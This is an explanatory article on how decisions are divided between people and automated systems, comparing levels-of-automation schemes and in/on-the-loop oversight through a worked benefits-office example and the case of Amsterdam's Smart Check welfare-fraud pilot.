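# Degrees of Automation in Human-Machine Decision-Making

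## What are the steps of a decision, and which can a machine take?

Degrees of automation describe how people and machines divide a decision. They range from a screen that shows a person the facts, with the person doing the rest, to a system that settles thousands of cases while a few people watch over it. Benefits offices, hospitals, banks and employers use systems along this range. Some rely on machine learning and others apply rules that a programmer wrote. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats both kinds as automated decision-making.

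The term "decision support system" dates from the 1970s and covers software that collects and analyses information and gives a decision-maker options or recommendations. *Trustworthy human-centric based Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Cabrera, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these tools from automated decision systems, which work without direct human involvement. But it also cites a definition that counts any tool that analyses or assists a government decision as an automated decision system. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, likewise defines an AI system as one that "either assists or replaces" human judgment. Definitions this broad can cover both a display that organises information and a computer that refuses a claim by itself, so a more precise description has to start from the parts of a decision.

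### The four stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a framework for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It uses a simple four-stage view of how people process information, in which they acquire information, analyse it, select an action and carry it out. For a benefits claim, acquiring means getting the application form and the tax record. Analysing means comparing them and judging whether the claimant qualifies. Selecting means choosing payment, refusal or a request for more papers, and carrying out means sending the money or the letter. *Impacts of machine learning on work* applies the scheme to all kinds of information-processing tasks, excluding only the physical work of robots.

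A machine can take over any of these stages entirely, partly or not at all. The level of automation at a stage is how much of that stage the machine does. The levels can differ widely within one decision. For example, a caseworker may judge a claim unaided from a paper file, then press a key that starts a fully automatic bank transfer. Conversely, a program may make the whole diagnosis, and a doctor may then choose the treatment without its help.

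The degree of automation is the overall amount, which rises with later stages and with higher levels within a stage. It gives an order and no measurement, and even the order has gaps. There is no obvious way to rank a system that does all of the analysis and none of the selecting against one that does a little of each. (Researchers have published several numbered scales, which the next section compares.)

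### One office, one claim

The running example is an invented benefits office that receives 10,000 claims a month. Of these, 500 are ineligible, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Ten caseworkers each have 120 hours a month to review claims. The office can err by paying a claimant who does not qualify or by refusing one who does.

In one claim from the pile, the claimant declares earnings of 900 euros for the month, which is under the benefit's limit of 1,200, but the tax record shows 1,400. The extra 500 euros are holiday pay from the previous year that a former employer paid late, and the office's rules do not count such arrears. The claimant attached a letter from the employer explaining this. The claim is therefore eligible, though it looks suspicious to anyone who sees only the declared earnings and the tax record.

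The office could handle this claim at any of five degrees of automation.

| What the system does | What the person does | What the person no longer sees or decides |
|---|---|---|
| *Data presentation*: gathers information and displays it | Interprets the information, judges the case, selects the action | Anything the system does not gather |
| *Pre-processing*: also filters, summarises, scores or ranks the information | Judges the case from the processed file and selects the action | Details that the filter drops or the score absorbs |
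| *Option selection*: produces or narrows the list of possible actions | Chooses one action from the list | Actions that never reach the list |
| *Recommendation approval*: settles on one action and holds it until a person agrees | Agrees or declines | The weighing of one action against the others |
| *Supervised automation*: decides and acts case by case | Designs, authorises and monitors the system; can stop or correct it | Single cases, unless a check, an alarm or an appeal brings one up |

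At data presentation, the caseworker finds the form, the tax record and the employer's letter side by side on her screen. She notices the gap between 900 and 1,400, reads the letter and pays the claim. She does all of the analysing and selecting herself, but she still depends on the system to fetch the documents. If nobody had connected it to the scanned post, the letter would not appear, and she would see no sign that it was missing.

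With pre-processing, the system compares the incomes before she opens the file. It gives the claim a risk score of 87 out of 100 and puts a short summary at the top that mentions the mismatch but not the letter. She can open the full file with one click, but whether she does depends on how much time she has and how much she infers from the score.

Offices also use scores of this kind to decide which files a person reads. One public-sector use that Leslie and colleagues list is sorting immigration applications into low, medium and high risk of fraud, to inform how much human oversight each application gets. If an application with a low score goes through unread, the sorting is the decision for that applicant.

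At option selection, the screen lists three actions: refuse the claim, ask the claimant for payslips, or refer the file to the fraud team. The designers removed immediate payment for every score above 80, so although the caseworker makes the choice, she cannot choose the right action for this claimant, who is eligible. She asks for payslips, the mildest of the three, and the claimant waits some weeks for money.

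Recommendation approval narrows her part further. The system selects refusal and drafts the letter. One button sends it, and another returns the claim for manual handling. Nothing happens until she presses one. Instead of asking what the office should do with the claim, she now asks whether she has a reason to stop a refusal. To answer that properly, she would have to go back to the tax record and the employer's letter, which is the work the office bought the system to spare her. EDPS similarly observes that decision support systems in general have already evaluated which data are relevant and drawn inferences from them by the time a suggestion reaches a person, so the output contains a series of smaller decisions.

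Under supervised automation, the system sends the refusal the same night. A caseworker sees the claim only if the claimant appeals or someone selects it in a sample. People still make decisions about the process as a whole. They set the score above which the system refuses a claim, authorise the system's use, and monitor how it behaves.

EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, describes this work in fairly concrete terms. Operators have explicit permission to override decisions and can halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. The institution records and analyses every override. Somebody samples the decision logs at a defined rate (the checklist gives 10% as an example) and includes different kinds of outcome. The checklist covers these supervisors in their own part,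 separate from the controls on training and explanation that apply to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people. According to the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly has a design fault and should stay out of production until the fault is fixed.

A better-designed system might not have refused this claim. EDPS gives income records that conflict with declared income as an example of a case that an automated welfare system should recognise and pass to a human operator. It also warns against assuming that a system will do so, since even one that detects high uncertainty may continue if it has no mechanism for handing over. An office with a working handover uses two degrees of automation at once, supervised automation for straightforward claims and one of the other four for difficult ones. A single label for the whole office would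 therefore be misleading, and the degree should be given for each type of case, and sometimes for a single step in handling it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public discussion uses fewer terms, which have an especially long history in the debate on autonomous weapons. They describe a person's position relative to the "loop", the cycle in which a system observes a situation, decides and acts. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the three standard positions. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action without a person's approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts independently while a person receives status updates and gives guidance. With a human out of the loop, the system acts on its own, perhaps after some initial instructions. According to the paper, approval suits separate actions with long gaps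 between them, such as planning a trajectory. Supervision suits situations where people may be too slow to make each decision, and full independence suits those where regular communication with an operator is impossible.

Practitioners tend to treat these positions as a sequence. Nearly all those interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that the human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to the human on the loop. One, speaking about the energy industry, described gradually releasing the human as confidence in the system grows. A defence project was the exception, because national law requires humans to be responsible for lethal decisions however capable the technology becomes.

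"In the loop" has become too broad a term, covering almost any human contribution. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes it as an approach in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. By that description, both someone who labelled training examples last year and a caseworker who signs a refusal today would be in the loop.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose dropping the spatial picture and asking what the person's contribution causes. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person. A human is on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default and the person can prevent or change the result. To apply this to the benefits office, suppose all ten caseworkers are away for a week. At the first four degrees, claims pile up, except for any that a low score lets through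 unread. Under supervised automation, payments and refusals still go out.

The same test separates approval from a veto, a person's power to stop an action that otherwise goes ahead. Suppose the office gives its caseworkers 24 hours to block each refusal. A claim that nobody gets round to is then refused, whereas under recommendation approval it would have waited, even though the screen may show the same draft letter and the same two buttons. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind at this point, while a scale of rising machine authority shows only one more step. This is a good reason to place the veto under supervised automation, even where a person could in principle look at every case.

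Corrective control can come at different times. A supervisor may watch live and step in before a decision takes effect, or read the logs every week and adjust the system for the future. People can also set limits beforehand, such as a rule that the system may never refuse a claim with an unread attachment. Baum and Laux count such limits as a form of being on the loop, provided that people can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. Under the aerospace definitions, the human is out of the loop when a system acts alone after initial guidance. The two vocabularies can therefore classify the same arrangement differently, so it is safer to ask what a person can still change, and when, than to rely on the label.

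One person can also hold several positions at once. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car changes lanes only if the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react.

### What "the human decides" leaves open

By the causal test, a person is in the loop at four of the five degrees, and at all four an office can truthfully say that a human makes the final decision. That statement can describe a caseworker who reads three documents and works out what they mean together, or one who looks at a drafted refusal and presses a button. Baum and Laux state that somebody who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them is still formally in the loop. They add that a well-prepared supervisor on the loop may protect people better than somebody who approves every case this way.

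EDPS lists as a flawed assumption the belief that no automated decision takes place as long as a human supervises. If the operator accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the process is in effect automated, which some writers call "quasi-automation". Poland's public employment service came close to this between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

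What the person could have concluded without the machine also matters. Baum and Laux compare a judge who weighs a risk score alongside the case file with a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through a computer overlay. Both are in the loop, since nothing happens unless they act, but the judge could in principle reach the same view without the score, while the surgeon could not make that judgment without the overlay. In the benefits office, a caseworker who has read the employer's letter can disagree with a score of 87, but one who has seen only the score, the summary and the draft refusal has no independent basis for doing so.

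## How have degrees of automation been classified?

At first, engineers had only lists of relative strengths to help them divide work between people and machines. A committee of the US National Research Council drew up a well-known one in 1951, before the design of a national air traffic control system. It rated machines higher on speed and consistency, and people higher on judgment and coping with variation. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) reports the criticism that such lists lead engineers to look for points where a machine can replace a person. The lists are also little help with shared tasks, where engineers need some idea of how much of the work each one does.

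### The ten levels

The most influential scale came from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. These vehicles could go where divers risked their lives, but nobody could yet build a robot that did one-off underwater jobs by itself, so people and computers had to share control. An experimental system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, was neither simply manual nor simply automatic. An operator could guide an arm to a nut, record a few positions and a force limit, and press a button to make the arm unscrew the nut alone. The operator could take over again by pulling on the control stick.

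Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels. The wording in general use today is a later one, which Parasuraman and colleagues printed in 2000.

| Level | Wording of 2000 | How the 1978 list differs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer offers no assistance: the human must take all decisions and actions | The human does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of decision or action alternatives, or | Hardly at all |
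| 3 | narrows the selection down to a few, or | The computer also suggests one option, which the human need not follow |
| 4 | suggests one alternative, and | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not take |
| 5 | executes that suggestion if the human approves, or | Hardly at all |
| 6 | allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution, or | The computer gives notice in plenty of time for the human to stop the action |
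| 7 | executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human, or | Hardly at all |
| 8 | informs the human only if asked, or | Hardly at all |
| 9 | informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to | Hardly at all |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human |

The 2000 version adds a step for a shortlist. In the 1978 list, levels 3 and 4 both concern a single suggestion, so a "level 3" system in one article may match a "level 4" system in another. The change at level 6 matters more. The 1978 list gives people plenty of time to stop an action, which is a real safeguard, while the restricted time in the 2000 version may be too short for anyone to look at the case. Other versions also circulate. The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration*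 (2020), a set of workshop slides, paraphrases the 1978 list with a level 1 that involves no automation, and adds a simplified scale without the shortlist or level 9.

At level 5 the system acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes. Baum and Laux see this as the point where the person's role changes in kind. If the benefits office's caseworkers review only 450 of 600 drafted refusals in a month, the other 150 claimants keep waiting at level 5, but at level 6 the office refuses them without a caseworker having read the drafts.

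The ten levels describe several different things. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many possible actions the person sees, levels 5 and 6 concern what happens if she does nothing, and levels 7 to 9 concern what she learns afterwards. These can vary separately. One office might send refusals automatically, inform a caseworker of each one and let her reverse it within a month. Another might send and report refusals in the same way but not let the caseworker reverse them. Both offices are at level 7, though the difference would matter a great deal to a claimant.

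The scale also leaves out the early stages of a decision. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 2 it already offers alternatives. A system that fetches the tax record or scores a claim at 87 out of 100 helps without offering alternatives, so it has no level of its own. Cummings describes the scale as mainly about authority, meaning who makes the final decision.

### Four stages, each with its own level

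The model that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed gives each of the four stages its own level, so a system has a profile of four levels instead of a single level, which is the important change for most purposes. Cummings reads the model as applying the same ten levels to every stage, although levels that deal with approval and veto fit selection much better than they fit fetching documents.

System A is one of two systems that the benefits office might buy. It fetches the form, the tax record and any letters, compares them and returns a verdict of "eligible" or "ineligible", but it proposes no action. The caseworker decides whether to pay, refuse or ask for more papers, and sends the letter herself. System A's profile is full automation of acquisition and analysis, and no automation of selection or carrying out.

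System B fetches the same papers but leaves the comparison to the caseworker. She reads them and enters her finding, and the system lists the three actions that the office's rules allow for that kind of finding. She picks one and sends the letter. System B therefore fully automates acquisition and partially automates selection, but leaves analysis and carrying out the action to her. On a bar chart, System A would have two tall bars side by side, and System B would have a tall bar, a gap and a short bar.

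A system counts as more automated if it has a higher level of automation or automates a later stage. These two rules are enough to rank some pairs of systems. For example, if the supplier of System A adds a shortlist of actions and changes nothing else, the new version is clearly more automated than the old one. But the rules give opposite rankings for System A and System B, because System A has the higher level and System B has the later stage.

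Adding up points does not solve the problem. Score each stage 0 for no automation, 1 for partial and 2 for full. Acquisition and carrying out are the same in both systems and drop out of the comparison. Let *a* be the weight of a point for analysis and *s* the weight of a point for selection:

- System A scores 2*a*.
- System B scores *s*.

With equal weights, System A is more automated, by 2 to 1. If a point for selection counts three times as much as a point for analysis, System B is ahead by 3 to 2. The order flips where *s* equals 2*a*, and the model gives no basis for choosing either weight. The score of 2 for full analysis is also arbitrary, since nobody has shown that full analysis is twice as much automation as partial analysis. If the scores were 0, 1 and 5 instead, the order would flip where *s* equals 5*a*.

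In technical terms, the degree of automation is therefore ordinal, and only a partial order.

Taken literally, the rule about later stages makes a hospital's infusion pump more automated than a diagnostic program, a ranking few people would agree with. The pump delivers a drug automatically after a doctor has made the diagnosis and chosen the dose, while the program does the entire analysis and leaves the treatment to the doctor. The pump ranks higher because carrying out a decision comes after analysis. The rule works tolerably well in research because systems that automate a late stage usually automate the earlier ones too, which a simple pump does not.

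It is also not always obvious which stage a machine has taken over. Once the office decides to refuse every claim that scores above 80, the risk score also selects the action, even though the program that produces it may not have changed.

### Schemes for control rooms and for public policy

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) classified automation for tasks in which an operator watches displays and keeps a changing process under control. They divided the work into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The human, the computer or both can perform each function, and they arranged ten such combinations in order. They wanted the intermediate levels to keep the operator involved.

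| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
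| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The main advantage of this scheme is that it separates producing options from choosing among them. The operator can add her own option at level 5 but not at level 7, the rigid system. A caseworker whose screen no longer offers "pay", and who cannot add it herself, is using a rigid system. The ten-level scale of 2000 might place her at level 3, along with a colleague who can add options.

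The middle of the table, however, has the same ranking problem. From level 6 (blended decision making) to level 7 (rigid system), the computer takes over generating options completely but no longer shares in selecting one. From level 7 to level 8, it takes over selecting, but the human again shares in generating options. Someone who ranked the levels mainly by who selects would put level 7 below level 6. By the reasoning above, these combinations have no firm order, although the table numbers them as if they did.

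Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that the federal government appointed, had a different purpose. Its opinion of 2019 dealt with the regulation of algorithms, and it asked how much a person's own decision still counts. It distinguished three classes:

- **Algorithm-based decisions** are human decisions that rest wholly or partly on information from algorithmic calculations.
- **Algorithm-driven decisions** are also human decisions, but the system's output shapes them so strongly that it restricts the person's real freedom to decide.
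- **Algorithm-determined decisions** take effect automatically, with no provision for a human decision in the individual case.

Whether a decision is algorithm-based or algorithm-driven depends on how people use the software. Suppose two benefits offices use the same risk score. In one, caseworkers have time to read the file and regularly disagree with the score. In the other, a manager questions every disagreement, and after a few months caseworkers stop disagreeing. The commission's definitions would put the offices in different classes, but their profiles of stages and levels would be the same. The three classes are therefore more informative about what people actually decide, but harder to apply, because nobody can classify a system from its technical documentation alone.

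### How the schemes fit together

None of the four schemes lines up exactly with the five degrees, and the gaps are in different places.

| Degree | Ten levels (2000) | Four stages | Endsley and Kaber | Data Ethics Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data presentation | No level of its own | Acquisition | No exact match; closest to 2 | Algorithm-based, if the system calculates anything |
| Pre-processing | No level of its own | Acquisition and some or all of analysis | No exact match; part of shared monitoring | Algorithm-based, or algorithm-driven if the score leaves little freedom |
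| Option selection | 2 and 3, usually 4 | Also part of selection | 4, 5 and 7 | Algorithm-based, or algorithm-driven if the list leaves little freedom |
| Recommendation approval | 5 | Also most of selection, and often carrying out once a person agrees | 6 | Algorithm-based or algorithm-driven, depending on how freely the person can decline |
| Supervised automation | 6 to 9 | Also all of selection and carrying out | 8 and 9 | Algorithm-determined |

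Level 4 of the ten-level scale is a borderline case. The computer suggests one action but has nothing ready to execute, so the person still has to take that action or another one. This is advice, and it leaves more of the choice to the person than a prepared refusal that needs one click. Level 10 has no row in the table because nobody supervises a computer that ignores people altogether. The same is true of Endsley and Kaber's full automation, in which the operator cannot intervene.

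Endsley and Kaber include monitoring displays, which the ten-level scale leaves out, but have no separate function for interpreting what the displays show. A system that shows two incomes side by side and one that reports a suspicious mismatch would both count as monitoring. The four-stage model separates the two, but it doesn't specify what happens if the person does nothing. "High automation of selection" covers both a refusal that waits for approval and one that goes out unless someone objects. To distinguish them, the model's user has to add that detail from the ten-level scale.

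The commission's classes make few distinctions at the lower end of automation. A caseworker who reads a sorted list of documents and one who sees a risk score can both be making algorithm-based decisions. Decisions subject to a veto are also hard to place in the commission's classes. If a refusal goes out unless someone objects within 24 hours, it takes effect automatically, even though the office gave a person the chance to intervene.

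All four schemes also describe one decision at a time. They have no place for the manager who sets the threshold at 80 or the auditor who samples the logs, and in supervised automation those people do most of the human work. (Some newer schemes for AI agents start from the user's role instead.)

### The dispute over levels

The purpose of levels is also disputed. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the idea of levels attractive but unproductive as a scientific basis for planning development. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) quotes this verdict with approval. The board based its view on how military systems work. A drone may take off by itself, fly its route under supervision and rely entirely on a person to identify a target. It therefore has no single level, and a programme that aims to raise its level has no clear goal. The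 board recommended that planners stop debating levels and look at how people and computers divide particular functions in each phase of a mission.

Defenders of the scale reply that engineers have expected too much of it. Shneiderman himself cites Sheridan's 2000 remark that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Cummings concedes that the levels are imperfect but says they were never meant as rigid design criteria. She says they gave engineers, many of whom had little training in how people interact with complex systems, a way to picture the possible designs and terms for discussing them.

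This is a fair defence of the 1978 scale but a weaker one of the 2000 model. Parasuraman and colleagues presented that model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, so it has to do more than supply vocabulary.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, took up this point in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. The issue opened with David Kaber's critique of the assumptions behind types and levels of automation, according to EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Kaber had contributed to the tradition he was criticising, as co-author of the 1999 scheme. Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that the model can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design if researchers simplify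 it in some respects and elaborate it in others.

Wickens's argument depends on treating the degree of automation as an order and asking what changes as the degree rises. He expects a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance when the automation fails, which experiments can test. An order is enough for this prediction, because a researcher can compare a design with a version that automates one more stage without knowing how much more automation that is. A buyer has a harder problem. Systems A and B come from different suppliers, and each is more automated than the other in one respect. The order does not rank them, so the office cannot use it to determine which carries the larger risk.

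Shneiderman's more basic objection is that a single scale from human control to automation wrongly assumes that more automation must mean less control. He finds the same mistake in the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for cars, which run from no automation to full autonomy. He proposes two separate axes instead, one for automation and one for human control. A surgical robot can be high on both, since it helps a surgeon make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach. An airbag is high on automation and low on control because there is no time for anyone to intervene. Playing the piano is low on automation and high on control because the purpose is human mastery.

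He also warns that too much automation and too much human control can both be deadly. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual, and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. To limit human control, an aircraft's reverse thrusters engage only when a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

Shneiderman is right that the ten-level scale can miss differences in human control. For example, two offices might both send refusals overnight. Caseworkers in the first can only stop the system, while those in the second can also change the threshold, test a new one on last month's claims and reverse any refusal. Both offices are at the same level, but caseworkers in the second have more control. For a single claim, though, there is still a trade-off between automation and human control. If the refusal went out before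 anyone saw it, no caseworker decided that claim, however good the controls over the system as a whole.

Shneiderman's surgical example is also less of a problem for a model with stages. Cummings points out that even the most advanced robotic surgery in 2014 was remote operation, with the doctor in direct control of the instruments. The surgeon chose each cut and the machine helped to carry it out, so the carrying out was partly automated but the selection was not. Shneiderman accepts that the stages refine the discussion but holds that the model still implies that full automation is the goal. That seems unfair, because the model was written to help designers decide how much to automate, and "fully manual" is one of the possible answers.

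Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich reject the question that all these schemes share, how to divide a task, and argue that how the parties depend on each other during the task matters more. Handing a job to a machine rarely removes the person's work, because it creates new work such as checking, correcting and supplying what the machine lacks. They therefore ask designers to go through a task step by step and record who can do each step, who could help, and what each party needs in order to do so. Three needs recur: each party must be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and influence it.

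Critics of levels of automation disagree about whether machines should be seen as partners. Johnson and his colleagues describe joint activity between people and machines, while Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates or partners and that designers who think of them that way will blur who is responsible. The step-by-step method is compatible with his point about responsibility, since it works just as well if the machine is only a tool that someone has to check.

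The method takes far more effort than assigning a level, and because it yields no ranking, it cannot replace an ordinal scale in research that compares more automation with less. But it reveals faults that a profile misses. For example, the profile of the benefits office's system shows that the machine does the analysis. A designer who asked what the caseworker needs to check that analysis would find that the employer's letter has to be on the caseworker's screen.

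## What does a person still decide when the system gathers and filters the information?

With data presentation and pre-processing, the caseworker still chooses the action, but she bases that choice on the information other people have decided to show her. In the claim with the late holiday pay, the outcome may depend on whether that information includes the employer's letter.

### What a plain display already settles

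Even when a display only gathers data, its designers have to choose the sources. An office can usually connect a program to the tax authority's database more easily than to a pile of scanned letters. Registers like this one tend to hold facts that can contradict a claimant, whose explanations tend to arrive as attachments. A display that draws only on registers may therefore give more grounds for suspicion than the whole file would.

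The UK Home Office's Asylum Policy Search is an AI assistant that finds and summarises information about the countries asylum seekers come from. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (Home Office, 2025) reports that, in a pilot in late 2024, caseworkers with the tool spent 37 minutes less per case on this research than a comparison group. The designers deliberately kept the tool narrow to protect caseworkers' autonomy and discourage over-reliance. It searched only two kinds of official document, and caseworkers still had to open the full document. Three quarters of the users surveyed thought developers could improve it, for instance by adding sources.

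The order of the documents and the default view also matter. If the caseworker reads the employer's letter first, she already has an explanation for the tax figure of 1,400 euros when she sees it, but if she starts with the tax record, she may open the letter looking for an excuse. The record might also list the 500 euros of holiday pay separately, but if the screen shows monthly totals by default, she has to click to see it.

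Missing data are harder to deal with than a bad order or default view, which a caseworker with enough time can make up for by reading everything. Reading everything doesn't help with a missing source unless she knows from somewhere else that it exists. An empty income field can mean that the claimant earned nothing, that the tax authority has no record of her, or that last night's query failed. If the screen shows "0" in all three cases, the caseworker may pay a claim that she should have asked about. With missing attachments, the error tends to hurt the claimant, because "no supporting documents" suggests that she didn't send any, even when the scanner failed.

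### Four kinds of pre-processing

Many systems combine filtering, summarising, scoring and ranking. For example, a program might score every claim, sort the claims by score, pass on those above a threshold and put a summary on top of each.

| Operation | What the caseworker can still check | What has left her view |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Every claim that reaches her, in full | Every claim that does not |
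| Summarising | Each statement in the summary, if she opens the source | Whatever the summary omits, unless she reads the source anyway |
| Scoring | Whether the file seems to fit the score | Usually how much each fact counted, and which facts did not count at all |
| Ranking | The claims she has time to open | The claims below the point where her time runs out |

A caseworker can correct a bad summary or score by reading the file, but a filter may keep the file from reaching her.

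### How much a filter can cost

Suppose the benefits office reviews only the claims that a filter flags and pays the rest. The filter flags 1,000 of the month's 10,000 claims, including 400 of the 500 ineligible ones.

| | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged, paid unread | 100 | 8,900 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

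Caseworkers catch 90% of the ineligible claims they see, which is 360. They overlook 40 and never see the other 100. The share of the relevant cases that a process finds is its *recall*. The filter's recall is 400 out of 500, or 0.8, and the caseworkers' recall on what reaches them is 0.9. The recall of the whole process is the product:

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The office therefore finds 72% of its ineligible claims. If the caseworkers never made a mistake, it would find 80%. Better training or more careful reading can recover at most the 40 claims that the caseworkers overlooked, because they never saw the other 100.

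To catch the ineligible claims that the filter misses, the office has to change the filter. Suppose a lower threshold flags 2,000 claims, including 450 of the ineligible ones. The filter's recall rises to 0.9, but the ten caseworkers still have 1,200 hours in total, so the time for each claim falls from 72 minutes to 36. The office catches more ineligible claims than before only if caseworkers identify more than 80% of the ones they see, since 0.9 × 0.8 equals the previous overall rate of 0.72.

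Even so, the filter is much better than no filter. If the caseworkers spent 72 minutes each on 1,000 claims picked at random, they would see about 50 ineligible ones and catch 45, or 9% of all the ineligible claims. If they reviewed all 10,000, they would have about seven minutes for each, and would have to catch more than 72% of the ineligible claims at that speed to do better than the filter. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the French data protection authority, points out that decision-support software has clear benefits for simple but labour-intensive tasks. Sorting 10,000 forms is such a task. The caseworker also still chooses what to do about every claim she reviews, and has ten times as long to decide as she would if all 10,000 were reviewed.

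The office pays 9,000 claims without anyone reading them, though, and for those it is running supervised automation, even if it calls the arrangement something else. So only people whose claims the filter flags can be wrongly refused. They include 600 eligible people, one of whom is the claimant with the late holiday pay. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of those 600, that is 30 people.

### Why the misses stay hidden

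At the end of the month, the office has recorded 1,000 reviews and 360 refusals for ineligibility. To check how well the process works, a manager might have a second team re-read the 1,000 files. That team could find the 40 ineligible claims that the caseworkers overlooked, and the manager would report that the office catches 90% of ineligible claims. The true figure is 72%, because another 100 ineligible claims were paid without review. Nothing in the records distinguishes them from the 8,900 correct payments.

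The error can grow when the office updates the filter. Suppose many of the 100 come from self-employed people, whose earnings reach the tax record late. If developers train the next version only on reviewed cases, it will have few examples of ineligible self-employed claimants to learn from. The new filter may then flag even fewer of them, which would further reduce their number in the following year's records.

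The remedy is to review some unflagged claims at random, but 100 such reviews would take one caseworker a whole month, or 120 hours. About one unflagged claim in 90 is ineligible, so she would find about one a month on average, and none in about a third of months. In the same time, she would find 36 ineligible claims by reviewing typical flagged ones. A manager who looks at one month's results could easily conclude that the random reviews are a waste of time. Over a year, though, they would turn up about a dozen ineligible claims, enough for a rough estimate of how many the filter misses. The office has no other way to get that estimate from its own reviews.

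### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a filter like this on real welfare applications in 2023. Staff already screened applications and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that there would be fewer investigations and a larger share of them would be justified.

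People still made the decisions on benefits. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for the system, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third decided. That is more human involvement than many offices have, but the system's flag determined which applications got this extra scrutiny.

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its model let people see how much each fact contributed to the score. This helps an investigator check whether the system has used a wrong address, but it would not help her notice a relevant fact outside the 15, because the explanation covers only what the model used.

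The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations of people whom staff had already found suspicious. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while in their ordinary work staff had flagged only about 7% of people. The city then used the model to screen every applicant.

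The effect on the threshold can be large. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Suppose that 0.56 was an accurate probability in the training data, where roughly half the cases deserved investigation. The evidence behind that score then raised even odds to 1.27 to 1 (0.56 divided by 0.44). If only 7% of ordinary applicants deserve investigation, the starting odds are 0.075 to 1, and the same evidence raises them to about 0.096 to 1, a probability of about 9%. This is only an illustration, since 7% is the share that staff flagged and nobody knows the true rate, but it shows how a threshold that looked strict in testing could be lax in use. Lighthouse Reports likewise concluded that the pilot's threshold was probably too low.

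The city also had to decide what would count as fair, which investigators don't decide when they review individual files. Its first model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, so non-Dutch people fared worse by this measure. But among the people it flagged, the flag was wrong for 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch, so Dutch people fared worse by this second measure. An investigator who sees only flagged files could notice the second pattern, but she would need figures on all applicants to work out the first.

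Amsterdam chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. Its data scientists changed the weights of the training cases until the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In a live pilot of nearly 1,600 applications, however, the model flagged more people than the old process and was no better at identifying the right ones. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, a reversal of the earlier bias, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city stopped the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

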